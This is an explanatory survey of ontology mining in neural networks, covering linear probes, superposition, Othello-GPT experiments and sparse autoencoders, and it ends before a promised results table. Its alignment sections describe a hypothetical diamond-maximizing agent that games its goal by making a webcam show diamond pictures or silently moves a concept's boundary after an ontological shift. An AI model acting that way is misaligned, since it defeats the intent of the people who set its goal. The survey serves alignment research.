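# Ontology mining and ontological shift: finding the concepts a trained AI system uses, tracking their change, and keeping goals intact

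## What an ontology is in a trained system, and why a change in it matters

An ontology is the set of categories and relations in which a system represents the world. Philosophers use the word for the study of what exists, and computer scientists borrowed it for a written specification of the kinds of thing a program deals with and how they relate. A hospital's database might list patients, drugs and diagnoses, and link each drug to the diagnoses it treats. Nobody writes such a specification for a neural network. Its categories form as training adjusts its numerical weights, and anyone studying the network has to recover them afterwards. *Unveiling Ontological Commitment in Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2024) applies the computer scientists' definition to deep networks, taking a network's ontology to be the categories, properties and relations it uses. It treats finding the concepts as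 the first step in extracting that ontology.

A concept here means a category that a system uses to predict or act. An ontological shift is a change in the concepts a system uses, or in what they cover. Shifts are an ordinary part of learning, but they become a problem when someone has stated a goal in the old concepts. An agent whose goal is not well defined in its new ontology is in an ontological crisis. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) illustrates this with an agent whose goal concerns the movement of atoms and whose new, quantum ontology may contain no atoms.

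### Activations, directions and superposition

A neural network computes in layers. A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a list of numbers for each token, and passes the lists through many layers. Each layer combines and transforms the lists according to its weights. The last layer yields a probability for every possible next token. An activation is the list of numbers the network computes at one layer for one input. An activation with 4,000 entries is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions.

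Researchers often look for concepts as directions in that space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) traces the idea's popularity to a regularity in early language models, where the difference between the activations for "king" and "queen" roughly equals the difference between those for "man" and "woman". The step from "man" to "woman", added to "king", therefore leads close to "queen", and its direction seems to represent gender. The regularity is less consistent than this example suggests. GloVe, a well-known set of word representations, solved 75% of such analogies in one test and fewer than 30% on a larger benchmark.

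*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives a mechanical reason to expect concepts to be stored as directions. Much of a network's computation is multiplication and addition, which can act on a quantity stored along a direction with little distortion. Experimenters have also found single directions for sentiment, truthfulness and refusal, and pushing activations along them changes a model's behaviour in the expected way. But the strong claim that every concept is a direction is almost certainly false for current language models. As counterexamples, Lee and colleagues list models that place the days of the week on a circle and models that place the numbers in an addition problem on a spiral. Such curves are still compatible with some versions of the idea. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) recovers geometric structure for the months from twelve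 simple features, each with its own direction, using only how their activity rises and falls together.

The choice of category matters as much as the shape. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a network that had learned the board game Othello from records of play. The experimenters trained linear probes, which are small classifiers that read a named property from activations. The probes reached 62–75% accuracy when the categories were "black" and "white" pieces, and 99% when they were "mine" and "yours". The network represented the board relative to the player about to move, so a researcher who tried only the colours might have concluded that it had no linear representation of the board.

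Even a highly accurate probe shows only that information is present in an activation, not that later layers use it. To show use, an experimenter has to alter the activation and observe the corresponding change in the output. Since a concept is by definition something the system uses, a successful probe finds only a candidate concept.

A space of *d* dimensions can hold at most *d* mutually perpendicular directions, but a network may represent far more than *d* concepts through superposition. The concepts' directions overlap, and each concept remains readable because few are active at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in small networks trained to compress a long list of values into a shorter one and then restore it. A purely linear network can at best keep the main axes of variation, but adding a slight non-linearity let the networks represent more values than the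 shorter list had entries.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, two concepts in a single dimension. Let *f*₁ and *f*₂ each equal 1 with probability *p*, independently, and 0 otherwise. The network stores only their difference, *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. To read the values back, take the positive part of *h* for the first concept and the positive part of −*h* for the second. This is exact when neither concept is present and when only one is. It fails when both are, because they cancel to zero, and that happens with probability *p*². The share of each concept's variance that the reading recovers is

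1 − *p*² / (*p*(1 − *p*)) = 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*),

which is about 99% when each concept appears in one input out of a hundred. The best linear reading recovers exactly half of the variance, however rare the concepts are. A poor score from a linear probe is thus weak evidence that a concept is missing.

A linear probe can sometimes read a concept accurately even when stored directions overlap, because the direction used for reading can differ from the one used for storage. In an example from *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), the stored directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, but a probe perpendicular to the "happy" direction reads "cat" perfectly, and "happy" can be read perfectly in the same way. Superposition also helps explain why single neurons are often poor guides to an ontology, since one neuron helps store several concepts. Extraction methods therefore return their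 own units, called features, and each feature is a candidate for a concept until further tests confirm it.

### Where the phrase "ontology mining" comes from

The term "ontology mining" comes from knowledge engineering, the craft of building stores of facts and rules that a computer can reason over. *The role of semantics in mining frequent patterns from knowledge bases* (Józefowska, Ławrynowicz and Łukaszewski, 2010) cites its use in papers by Fanizzi, d'Amato and colleagues from 2006 to 2008. Engineers often treat a knowledge base written in description logic (a family of formal languages for categories and relations) as an ontology, so methods that learn patterns from such a base came to be called ontology mining. *ML and KG* (d'Amato, 2021) defines the term as all activities that discover hidden knowledge in ontological knowledge bases.

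In that field the ontology is a written document, such as the Gene Ontology that biologists maintain, and the miner looks for unstated regularities in it. A miner studying a trained network has no such document and has to find the ontology itself. *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies Towards Explainable AI* combines the two kinds of work by using small classifiers to map the internal state of an image-classifying network to the concepts of a written ontology.

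Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of networks, more often call the work probing, dictionary learning or feature recovery. Shi and colleagues sort the methods into four families. Probes test for a property the researcher has chosen in advance. Sparse dictionaries, the best known of which is the sparse autoencoder, learn features from unlabelled activations. A third family replaces part of the network's computation with a more readable substitute, and a fourth splits the trained weights into components. Comparing two versions of a model is called "model diffing". The word "ontology" sometimes appears too, as in the full title of *Asking without Telling* (2020), which includes the phrase "latent ontologies" in reference to language representations.

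### The diamond maximizer

Alignment researchers want to find a system's ontology so that they can attach a goal to something in it. Ontology identification is the problem of tying a goal to the right things in the world, whatever ontology the agent comes to use. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article from an online encyclopaedia with extensive material on AI alignment, introduces the problem with an agent told to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The agent has unlimited computing power, and the amount of diamond is precisely defined as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. Two difficulties remain even though the example leaves out human values.

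*Unknown substrate* means that the programmer does not know what diamond ultimately consists of. A carbon atom has a nucleus with six protons, protons consist of quarks, and quarks may consist of something undiscovered. *Unknown representation* means that the programmer knows what diamond is but cannot find it in the agent's model of the world.

AIXI is the purest case of unknown representation. It is a theoretical agent whose hypotheses about the world are all the computer programs that could predict its sensory input. The best program may contain a detailed model of the agent's surroundings, but there is no general rule for counting the diamonds that an arbitrary program represents. The programmer understands only the program's output, such as a prediction of the signal from a webcam. An agent given a goal in terms of that signal would arrange for the webcam to show pictures of diamonds.

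Suppose the programmers, who know atomic physics but not nuclear physics, remove this difficulty by restricting the agent to hypotheses in which the world consists of classical atoms. These hypotheses represent each carbon atom as a token of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function, the rule that assigns a number to each state of the world, counts the type-6 tokens whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 tokens.

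Now the agent sees the results of quantum experiments. None of its hypotheses allow atoms to have parts, so the simplest one that fits the data is that a giant computer, built out of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the result to the webcam. The agent then acts to increase the expected amount of diamond in the supposed universe outside the simulation, and we can't predict what it would do in the real one. Giving zero probability to every universe made of quarks leads to the same behaviour as giving all such universes the same utility, so the programmers have in effect built an agent that values only carbon atoms that have no parts.

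A sensible agent would conclude that carbon atoms had been six-proton nuclei all along and would count those nuclei. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding but gives no formula for it. Having the agent ask its programmers may only raise the same problem again, because the agent must then work out what "programmers" refers to in a world-model that has just changed.

A commenter on the article argues that the problem is an artifact of the example. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition into a fixed model of the world, which everyone agrees is a dead end for real goals. An agent that has learned what "programmer" refers to could use the same learning mechanism again after its model of physics changes, and its beliefs about the referent would probably adjust along with everything else. This is a good argument against hand-coded tokens, and nobody builds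 language models that way. It does not settle whether the referent of a learned concept would adjust as the designers want. The commenter also grants that getting an agent to pursue things in the world at all is a real problem.

For trained networks, unknown representation is the more pressing difficulty, and it is the one ontology mining addresses. According to Arbital's article, it should also arise first, because an agent is likely to find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers new physics. Inspecting a model helps less with unknown substrate, because inspection cannot reveal a fact about the world that the model does not contain.

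### Three kinds of change

Ontological shifts affect goals in different ways. The simplest shift is the appearance or disappearance of a concept, as when atoms disappear in de Blanc's quantum ontology. A goal defined in terms of a concept that disappears no longer refers to anything, which leaves the agent in an ontological crisis.

A concept can also survive while its boundary moves. Once the diamond maximizer knows about neutrons, it can distinguish carbon-14 from ordinary carbon, which forms the same chemical bonds but has two fewer neutrons. Its old goal doesn't specify whether carbon-14 counts, because the old ontology didn't distinguish the two. Arbital compares this with the question of whether chimpanzees are persons, where facts about their brains and abilities don't settle how much anyone should value them. Any choice of new boundary involves a value judgement, and the agent may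 make it without anyone noticing. A moved boundary is arguably more dangerous than a vanished concept, because the goal still yields a number for every state of the world and there is no sign of an error.

Finally, a network can change how it represents a concept without changing what the concept means. Shi and colleagues give the example of two concepts, each stored on its own neuron, in an activation space that is then rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both concepts, but the network has lost no information, because the concepts' directions are still perpendicular and rotating back restores the original. This is not strictly an ontological shift, since the concepts and what they cover are the same. It still breaks any tool fixed to the old location, such as a probe or a utility function that counts type-6 tokens.

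These changes are harder to tell apart than to define. If a probe stops working after further training, the concept may be gone, its boundary may have moved, or the network may just store it along another direction. Researchers also have no agreed standard for when two representations count as the same. According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), the hypothesis that concepts are directions is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same. A researcher who counts a representation as unchanged after any rotation will report fewer changes than one who does not.

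### Whether networks have ontologies at all

All of this assumes that a network has an ontology to find. *deconfusing ontology in ai alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions that assumption. According to the post, talk of ontologies implicitly divides cognition into two stages. A function *O* translates the input into internal categories, and a function *R* reasons over them, so the whole system is *F*(*x*) = *R*(*O*(*x*)). This could mean only that the system can be described this way, or, more strictly, that its computation actually passes through these two stages and a researcher could find where *O* ends and *R* begins. Under both readings, *R* has to match some form of symbolic reasoning, such as a network of probabilistic dependencies.

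The author sees little reason to expect neural networks to perceive first and then reason. That two-stage picture comes from how human thought seems from the inside, and it may be wrong even for humans. In an image classifier, later layers probably keep filtering and combining as earlier ones do, with no point where perception ends and reasoning starts. Or a network might allow many different cuts between the two, each with its own categories. If every layer offers a valid cut, the word "ontology" explains very little.

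John Wentworth's "gooder regulator" theorem seems to point the other way. It shows that a system must reconstruct the best available probability distribution over states of the world if it stores as little as possible about its training data and still performs optimally across a large enough range of tasks. The post accepts the proof but argues that it doesn't apply to real networks. The theorem allows learning only in the part of the system that builds the model, whereas training adjusts every part of a network, and no real network trains on such a range of tasks.

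The replies under the post mostly defend a weaker notion. One commenter drops the two stages and defines an ontology as the unobserved quantities that a learner posits to explain its data, and the relations between them. For this commenter, what matters is how an agent divides up its models. A second commenter points out that alignment researchers are often talking about future, more agent-like systems, but concedes that people dispute whether such systems will have a distinct world-model. Another reply counts any categorization as an ontology. On this view, even a sensor that switches a voltage when the light passes a threshold has one, and the open question is how complex a given system's ontology is.

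The light sensor is a weak example, because no one could attach a worthwhile goal to its single category. The appeal to future systems doesn't help someone who has to inspect a present one. Unobserved quantities are a more useful notion, because experiments can look for them, and the Othello network shows that at least some networks represent the state of a world that appears in their input only as a list of moves. One network may still have many ontologies, as the objection says. Experiments by Lee and colleagues support a similar caution, since they show that whether a concept has a linear representation depends on the model, the layer, the data, and how the researcher specifies the concept. A claim about "the" ontology of a network needs the same qualifications.

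### The order of the tasks

The work starts with concepts that a researcher can name in advance, because definite questions are the easiest to test. It then moves to methods that need no list of concepts, and to the problem of putting their output into human terms. Once researchers have found a system's concepts, they can follow them through pretraining and fine-tuning, check whether they keep their meaning over a conversation, and try to change them on purpose. The diamond maximizer's question becomes practical only after this work: how to restate a goal after its concepts have changed, under what conditions one ontology translates into another, and how to tell whether the goal that a system actually learned has survived the change.

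## Testing for a concept that can be named in advance

The usual test for a concept that a researcher can name is a linear probe. The researcher runs the network on many inputs, saves the activation at one layer for each, and labels each activation with the true value of the property. The probe has one list of weights for each category. It scores a category by multiplying the activation by that category's weights, entry by entry, and adding up the results. Its answer is the category with the highest score. A fitting procedure adjusts the probe's weights until its answers match the labels as closely as possible, while the network stays fixed. The researcher then measures accuracy on inputs held out from the fitting, because a probe can do well on familiar examples by memorising them.

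A probe can be no more reliable than its labels, and for many concepts the labels are debatable. Board games avoid this problem because the rules determine the state of every square after every move. Much of the best evidence about probing therefore comes from the network trained on records of Othello games.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer network of the same type as a language model, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Given the squares played so far, in order, it predicts which moves could legally come next. Its training data included neither the rules nor a description of the board, yet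 Garg found in *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) that it predicts a legal move in 99.94% of positions.

A disc can change colour several times during a game, so the list of moves does not directly show which colour is on each square. Li and colleagues' linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" misclassified 20.4% of squares, while their nonlinear probes, small networks with one hidden layer, misclassified only 1.7%. These results suggested that Othello-GPT represented the board, but not along directions in its activations.

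Neel Nanda suspected that the model used a simpler representation. Nanda's post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes some neurons that were active only on every other move. One neuron in layer 5 seemed to detect white on D1 together with black on E2 when black was to move, and the opposite colours when white was to move. These two conditions are the same if the pieces are labelled "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, since D1 is yours and E2 is mine in both cases.

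In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) fitted probes to these categories and tested them on 1,000 held-out games. An activation in Othello-GPT is a vector with 512 entries, and the probe has a direction in that space for each of the three states of each square. The table gives the range of accuracy across layers.

| Method | Categories | Accuracy |
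|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on a network with random weights | Board state | 34–37% |
| Most common colour for each square and move number | Board state | 62% |
| Linear probe | Black, white, empty | 62–75% |
| Nonlinear probe | Black, white, empty | 63–99% |
| Linear probe | Mine, yours, empty | 91–99.6% |

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own version of the network and got much the same result. Probes for colour were at most about 76% accurate, and their accuracy fell slightly with depth. The accuracy of probes for ownership rose from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the last three.

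### Why colour defeats a linear probe

For an occupied square, let *o* be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Let *c* be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Then

*c* = *o* × *t*.

For example, when white is to move, *t* = −1 and a disc belonging to the mover has *o* = +1, so *c* = −1 and the disc is white.

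Suppose the network stores *o* and *t* along two directions but does not store their product. A linear probe can then compute only *a* + *bo* + *dt*, for some fixed numbers *a*, *b* and *d*. If *o* and *t* are independent and each is equally often +1 and −1, the average of this sum multiplied by the colour is

E[(*a* + *bo* + *dt*) × *ot*] = *a*E[*o*]E[*t*] + *b*E[*o*²]E[*t*] + *d*E[*o*]E[*t*²] = 0,

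because every term contains the average of *o* or of *t*, and both averages are zero. The colour also averages zero, so no choice of weights gives a sum that correlates with it. Logistic regression, a standard way to fit a probe, then does best with *b* and *d* at zero and gives each colour even odds.

This also explains why the colour probes reached only about 75% accuracy. An Othello game starts with four discs and each move adds one, so discs cover about 53% of the squares on average. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colours at random would score 47% + 53%/2, or about 73%. Real games don't fit the assumptions exactly, because the player who has just moved has just captured discs. "Yours" is therefore probably more common than "mine", so knowing whose turn it is gives a slight clue to the colour.

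A nonlinear probe avoids the problem because its hidden layer can multiply ownership by turn. Nanda conjectures that Li and colleagues' probes did this, reading the two separately and then combining them. The derivation also implies that a linear probe for colour should work if the turn never varies, since *c* then equals either *o* or −*o*. Nanda found that a linear probe fitted only to positions with the same player to move is nearly perfect on those positions, and works reasonably well on the others if its output is reversed.

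The first probes had tested for the concept in the wrong terms. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions" and point out that the right terms are not always obvious, even in hindsight. For example, a network that predicts gravity might have a neuron that stores the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron can be described as a nonlinear representation of distance or as a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law.

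### What an accuracy figure is worth

A network computes its activations from its input, so a probe cannot find information that the input lacks. *Before the Choice* (2026) frames the question as how the network represents, organises and possibly uses the information it already has. A powerful enough probe could recover the list of moves from the activations and work out the board by itself, so its high accuracy would not show whether the network had done so.

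John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A control task replaces the real labels with arbitrary ones, which a probe can learn only by memorising them. In one example, from *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (2023), the real task is to identify a word's part of speech from 17 possibilities, and the control task gives each word in the training set one of 17 labels at random. The selectivity of the probe is

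selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

When a probe has low selectivity, one cannot tell whether it relied on spurious features, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), so the network may still have the property. Measuring selectivity matters because even random features contain a good deal of information that a probe can read, as Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers*. Hewitt and Liang found that probes identified parts of speech about as accurately from one layer of ELMo, an early language model, as from a random representation. The probe on ELMo was much more selective, however, so accuracy alone did not show the difference between the two.

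A probe's score on a control task depends on the representation as well as on the probe, so subtracting it from the score on the real task can penalise a network for keeping words easy to tell apart. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probing method that scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. By that measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, although other tests suggested the opposite. The effect of the representation showed when the experimenters repeated the control task on a network with random weights, and accuracy dropped sharply for all three methods they compared.

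Garg offers a different comparison: how well can one predict the property from a simple description of the input, without the network? That accuracy is the floor, and the most that the full input allows is the ceiling. The useful figure is the share of the gap that the probe covers,

(probe accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For Othello the ceiling is 100%, because the moves determine the board. Garg's floor uses a record of who placed each disc and when, but ignores later changes of colour. For black and white, this floor is 80%, higher than the 74% that Garg's linear colour probe reaches, so that probe gives no evidence that the network tracks captures. For "mine" and "yours", the floor is 81% and the linear probe reaches 99%, which covers 92% of the gap between floor and ceiling.

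The same comparison weakens some claims about language models. Published probes predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat's activations with 94–98% accuracy, but a classifier given only the words of the conversation reaches 92–98%, because the role-played users' wording largely revealed these attributes. Probes for truth do better: some fitted to comparisons of numbers reached 97% on statements about Spanish–English translations, where a classifier based on wording reached 49%. This rules out wording as the explanation, although probes for factuality can still reverse during a conversation.

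### Whether the network uses what the probe finds

None of these comparisons shows that the network uses the property. *Before the Choice* cites work by Ravichander and colleagues, who found that probes can be highly accurate for properties a model does not need for its task.

To test for use, Nanda and colleagues altered the activations by adding directions from their probe. To turn one of the opponent's discs into one of the mover's own, they replaced the activation *x* at every layer with

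*x*′ = *x* + *αw*,

where *w* is the "mine" direction for that square and *α* sets the strength of the push. To remove a disc, they added the "empty" direction. The rules of Othello determine which moves would be legal on the altered board. If there are *N* of them, the experimenters compared them with the network's top *N* predictions and counted both the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out.

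Over 1,000 test cases, the unaltered network averaged 2.72 errors relative to the board with one changed disc, and the intervention reduced this to 0.10. For removed discs, the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02. Li and colleagues had already achieved similar results with a more complicated method, even on boards that no legal game could produce, which is hard to explain by memorised sequences of moves.

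Nanda and colleagues also found directions for "flipped", meaning that a disc has just changed colour. Subtracting the direction for a flipped disc reduced errors from 1.69 to 0.49, so this concept too affects the predictions. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board does, so the network doesn't rely only on the board to predict moves. Changing the network's representation of the board still changes the predictions at that stage, which suggests that several mechanisms work side by side.

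Hazineh and colleagues intervened on one layer at a time and found places where a probe could read the board but the model apparently did not use it. In the last two layers, probe accuracy was near its peak, but the interventions had no effect on the next move. A one-layer network played legal moves about 95% of the time and represented the board linearly, but changing that representation did not change its predictions either. These failures are weaker evidence than the successes. Little computation remains after the last layers, so a change there has little opportunity to affect the move. Nanda and colleagues also found that an intervention has to cover enough layers to work. If it covers too few, later layers may still draw on earlier, unaltered information.

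The neurons that respond to the board provide more detailed evidence of use. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, fitted a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to each neuron's activity. Short trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 well. Many of the rules specify a pattern of discs that makes a particular move legal. The researchers then switched off the neurons for one pattern at a time. Excluding squares near the centre, the move's probability fell below 1% of its former value in 7.7% of cases where that pattern made the move legal, and in 0.76% of cases where a different pattern did. The effect is specific to the pattern but incomplete, so other mechanisms must contribute.

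### Removing the concept

Adding a direction shows that the network responds to it, but the network might hold the same information elsewhere. To test for such copies, Singh and colleagues fitted a probe for each square at the end of layer 5, using 50,000 games, and it reached 99.4% accuracy on held-out games. Two directions are enough to separate three categories, so they removed those two directions from the activations and fitted a new probe to what was left. Its accuracy was 33%, the same as choosing randomly among three answers. That exact figure is hard to interpret, because always answering "empty" would score about 46% on ordinary positions, by Garg's count, but the drop in accuracy is clear. They found no second copy of the board that a linear probe could read at that layer.

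This result does not hold for networks in general. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, ran a similar test on small networks that tracked either the nesting depth of brackets or whether a string contained an odd number of ones. Removing the probe's directions barely changed a new probe's score, which stayed at 100% for bracket depth and went from 98.7% to 98.8% for odd or even.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (*y*, *y*), and the original probe reads the first. Deleting that number leaves (0, *y*), and a new probe can read *y* from the second. The network will now fail if it uses the first number and work as before if it uses the second. Neither result shows whether the network depends on the information, because the deletion didn't remove it.

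Jiang's remedy is to remove a direction, fit a new probe, and repeat until no linear probe does better than chance, then compare the result with removing an equal number of random directions. On the odd-or-even task and another that tracks a sequence of permutations, removing a single direction had reduced the networks' accuracy by at most 4.9%. Repeated removal showed that the networks did depend on the information. It eliminated 78–98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and network, while removing random directions eliminated no more than 4%.

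In one exceptional run, a new probe fell to chance after 23 removals, but the network still solved the task. The information may have survived in a nonlinear form, which linear removal cannot rule out. Successful interventions can also mislead. Jiang cites a demonstration by Makelov and colleagues that changing the activations can alter the output as if a concept had changed, while working through a normally dormant pathway. The case for "mine" and "yours" is strong because it combines accurate probes, successful interventions and the absence of a second linear copy, and each of these covers a weakness in the others.

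### Relations and rules

An ontology includes relations as well as categories, and a list of directions leaves the relations out. The usual probe has 192 directions, one for each state of each square, and nothing in it indicates that "mine on C3" and "mine on C4" have anything in common. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe that separates squares from their contents. It learns a vector **r** for each square, a vector **f** for each of the three states, and a map that turns the activation into a matrix *B*. The score for square *s* in state *c* is

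**r**ₛᵀ *B* **f**꜀.

The probe reached 99% accuracy with about 58% as many parameters as the linear probe. Its parameters also nearly reproduce the 192 directions. Some shared structure was to be expected, but compressing the linear probe to the same size by a standard method gave only 85% accuracy.

The learned vectors also reflect the geometry of the board. About 60% of the squares with the most similar vectors are neighbours on the board, a much higher share than in two control probes fitted to artificial data. Changing the matrix *B* alters the predicted moves as intended. Lee and colleagues claim only that the network's directions can be factored into squares and states, not that the network itself keeps the two apart. The method also requires the researcher to know in advance which structure to look for, just as an ordinary probe requires the right categories.

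In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) tested whether a network's concepts of "mine" and "yours" still apply when the rules change. They trained networks on pairs of games, such as ordinary Othello and a version in which trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. Probes for ownership worked in every game, and directions from one game changed the predicted moves in the other almost as well as that game's own directions did. When two games had identical rules but the names of the squares were scrambled, their directions looked unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.03, where 1 means identical. A single rotation for each layer raised this to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions treated the same way. The network thus used the same concepts for both games but stored them along different directions.

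Researchers have also begun to look for the rules themselves. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) inserted illegal moves into games and trained probes to recognise them. A probe that classified moves as legal or illegal was right 89% of the time. A probe that also had to identify the kind of illegal move (playing on an occupied square, trapping no discs, or making a move that only the opponent could make) was right 78% of the time. A detector that needs no labels, based on how far the activation moves from one turn to the next, did better than chance but confused many legal and illegal moves. Cao and colleagues have not yet tried to alter these distinctions inside the network, so they leave open whether it uses them.

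Accurate probes on ordinary games do not guarantee that a network treats a board the same way regardless of the moves that led to it. Vafa and colleagues studied a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games instead of random play. It would predict a move after one opening and reject the same move after another opening that led to the same board. When the experimenters replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the resulting games were invalid.

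## Extracting concepts without a list drawn up in advance

The probes for Othello-GPT needed labels for every category they were meant to detect, and labelling by colour nearly hid the categories that the network uses. In *Asking without Telling*, Julian Michael, Jan Botha and Ian Tenney use latent subclass learning, which needs labels for only one coarse distinction, such as whether a phrase names an entity (a person, a place, a date and so on). While learning this distinction, the probe also has to sort the entities into subclasses, for which it has no labels.

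For each phrase the probe computes 32 scores, *s*₁ to *s*₃₂, one per subclass. The probability that the phrase names an entity is

*P* = *S* / (1 + *S*), where *S* = exp(*s*₁) + … + exp(*s*₃₂).

The phrase belongs to the subclass with the highest score. One high score is enough to bring *P* close to 1, and the labels do not determine which one. Without further guidance, a probe on BERT, a language model of the same generation as ELMo, used the equivalent of about three equally common subclasses. Michael and colleagues added two terms to the training objective, one to reward spreading the phrases over many subclasses and one to reward assigning each phrase to a single subclass with confidence. This raised the number to 7.0, compared with 9.7 for the human labels, but accuracy on the coarse distinction fell from 96% to 88%.

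An F1 score measured how well the subclasses matched human categories. F1 combines precision, the share of a detector's positive answers that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases it finds, and equals 1 only when both are perfect. ELMo's subclasses matched "person" well (0.81) and "date" poorly (0.38). BERT's subclasses matched "date" (0.70) better than "person" (0.48), because they mixed people with countries and nationalities. Neither model's subclasses picked out laws, languages or events, which all scored 0.03 or less. The human annotators had separated cardinals ("three") from ordinals ("third"), but not small numbers from large ones. Both models' subclasses separated small numbers, up to roughly seven, from large ones and grouped the small ones with the ordinals.

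A match of this kind is strong evidence, since the probe had no labels distinguishing people from dates. The method can easily overlook a category, so a missing match is only weak evidence that the model lacks it. For example, BERT splits rare words, including many names, into pieces, which alone may make its category of people harder to recover.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder dispenses even with the coarse label. Researchers run a model over a large body of text, save the activations at one layer, and train the autoencoder to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. An encoder turns the activation *x*, with *n* entries, into *m* feature strengths, where *m* is usually much larger than *n*:

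*f* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation:

*x̂* = *f*₁*d*₁ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ + *c*.

Here *E* is a matrix of weights, *b* and *c* are offsets, and *d*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(*f*₁ + … + *f*ₘ).

The squared distance is the reconstruction error. The rest is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most feature strengths to zero, and *λ* sets its weight. The directions must have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

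The penalty also reduces the strengths of the features that remain. If the activation is exactly one dictionary direction, the best strength *f* minimises (1 − *f*)² + *λf*, which gives *f* = 1 − *λ*/2 instead of 1. Several later designs avoid this shrinkage. A TopK autoencoder keeps the *k* largest strengths, sets the others to zero and needs no penalty. BatchTopK applies the limit to the average over a batch, so some activations can use more features than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature and sets any strength below it to zero.

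Even without a penalty, an encoder this simple makes errors when features overlap. Take three features in a plane, with directions at 120 degrees to each other:

*d*₁ = (1, 0), *d*₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), *d*₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

Let the encoder use the same three directions, with no offsets. A feature's score is the dot product of its direction with the activation, as in a linear probe. Each direction's dot product is 1 with itself and −1/2 with either of the others. If the activation is *d*₁, the scores are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. ReLU leaves (1, 0, 0), and the decoder returns *d*₁ exactly. If the activation is *d*₁ + *d*₂, the scores are 1/2, 1/2 and −1. ReLU leaves (1/2, 1/2, 0), and the decoder returns (*d*₁ + *d*₂)/2, which has the right features at half their strength.

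Rescaling the encoder does not solve the problem. Suppose the encoder multiplies every score by *w* and adds *b*. The single feature then requires *w* + *b* = 1, and the pair requires *w*/2 + *b* = 1. Both hold only if *w* = 0, in which case the encoder ignores the activation. The method therefore works best when overlapping features are rarely active together, which superposition also requires.

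The researcher also has to choose the size of the dictionary, and the loss does not identify a best size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. The error fell from 2.72 to 1.14 as the dictionaries grew and was still falling at the largest size, while the number of active features stayed between 35 and 44. Larger dictionaries also tend to split features. In one case, a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded text.

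Some of the finer features are combinations that the penalty favours. For example, a network might represent three colours and three shapes along perpendicular directions. A dictionary of six features describes a blue square with "blue" and "square", each at strength 1, for a penalty of 2*λ*. A dictionary of nine can have a feature for each combination, such as "blue square". The direction of that feature is the sum of the "blue" and "square" directions, shortened to length 1, so its strength is √2 and the penalty is about 1.41*λ*. The reconstruction is equally good, but the larger dictionary no longer shows that colour and shape are separate properties.

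### The board-game benchmark

Nobody knows which features a perfect dictionary for a language model would contain. Board games again offer a partial substitute for this knowledge, because the true state of the board is known. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained more than 500 autoencoders each on Othello-GPT and a similar network for chess. They took activations only from positions with white to move, so "black" and "yours" always referred to the same pieces.

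They scored each dictionary in two ways, coverage and reconstruction. For coverage, they found the single feature that best detected each possible fact about a square, such as "black disc on C4", and averaged the F1 scores of these features. Reconstruction allows several features per fact. Using one set of games, they listed for each fact every feature that, when active, indicated the fact correctly at least 95% of the time. On new games, they predicted a fact whenever any feature on its list was active, and computed F1 for the whole board. The table gives the best results.

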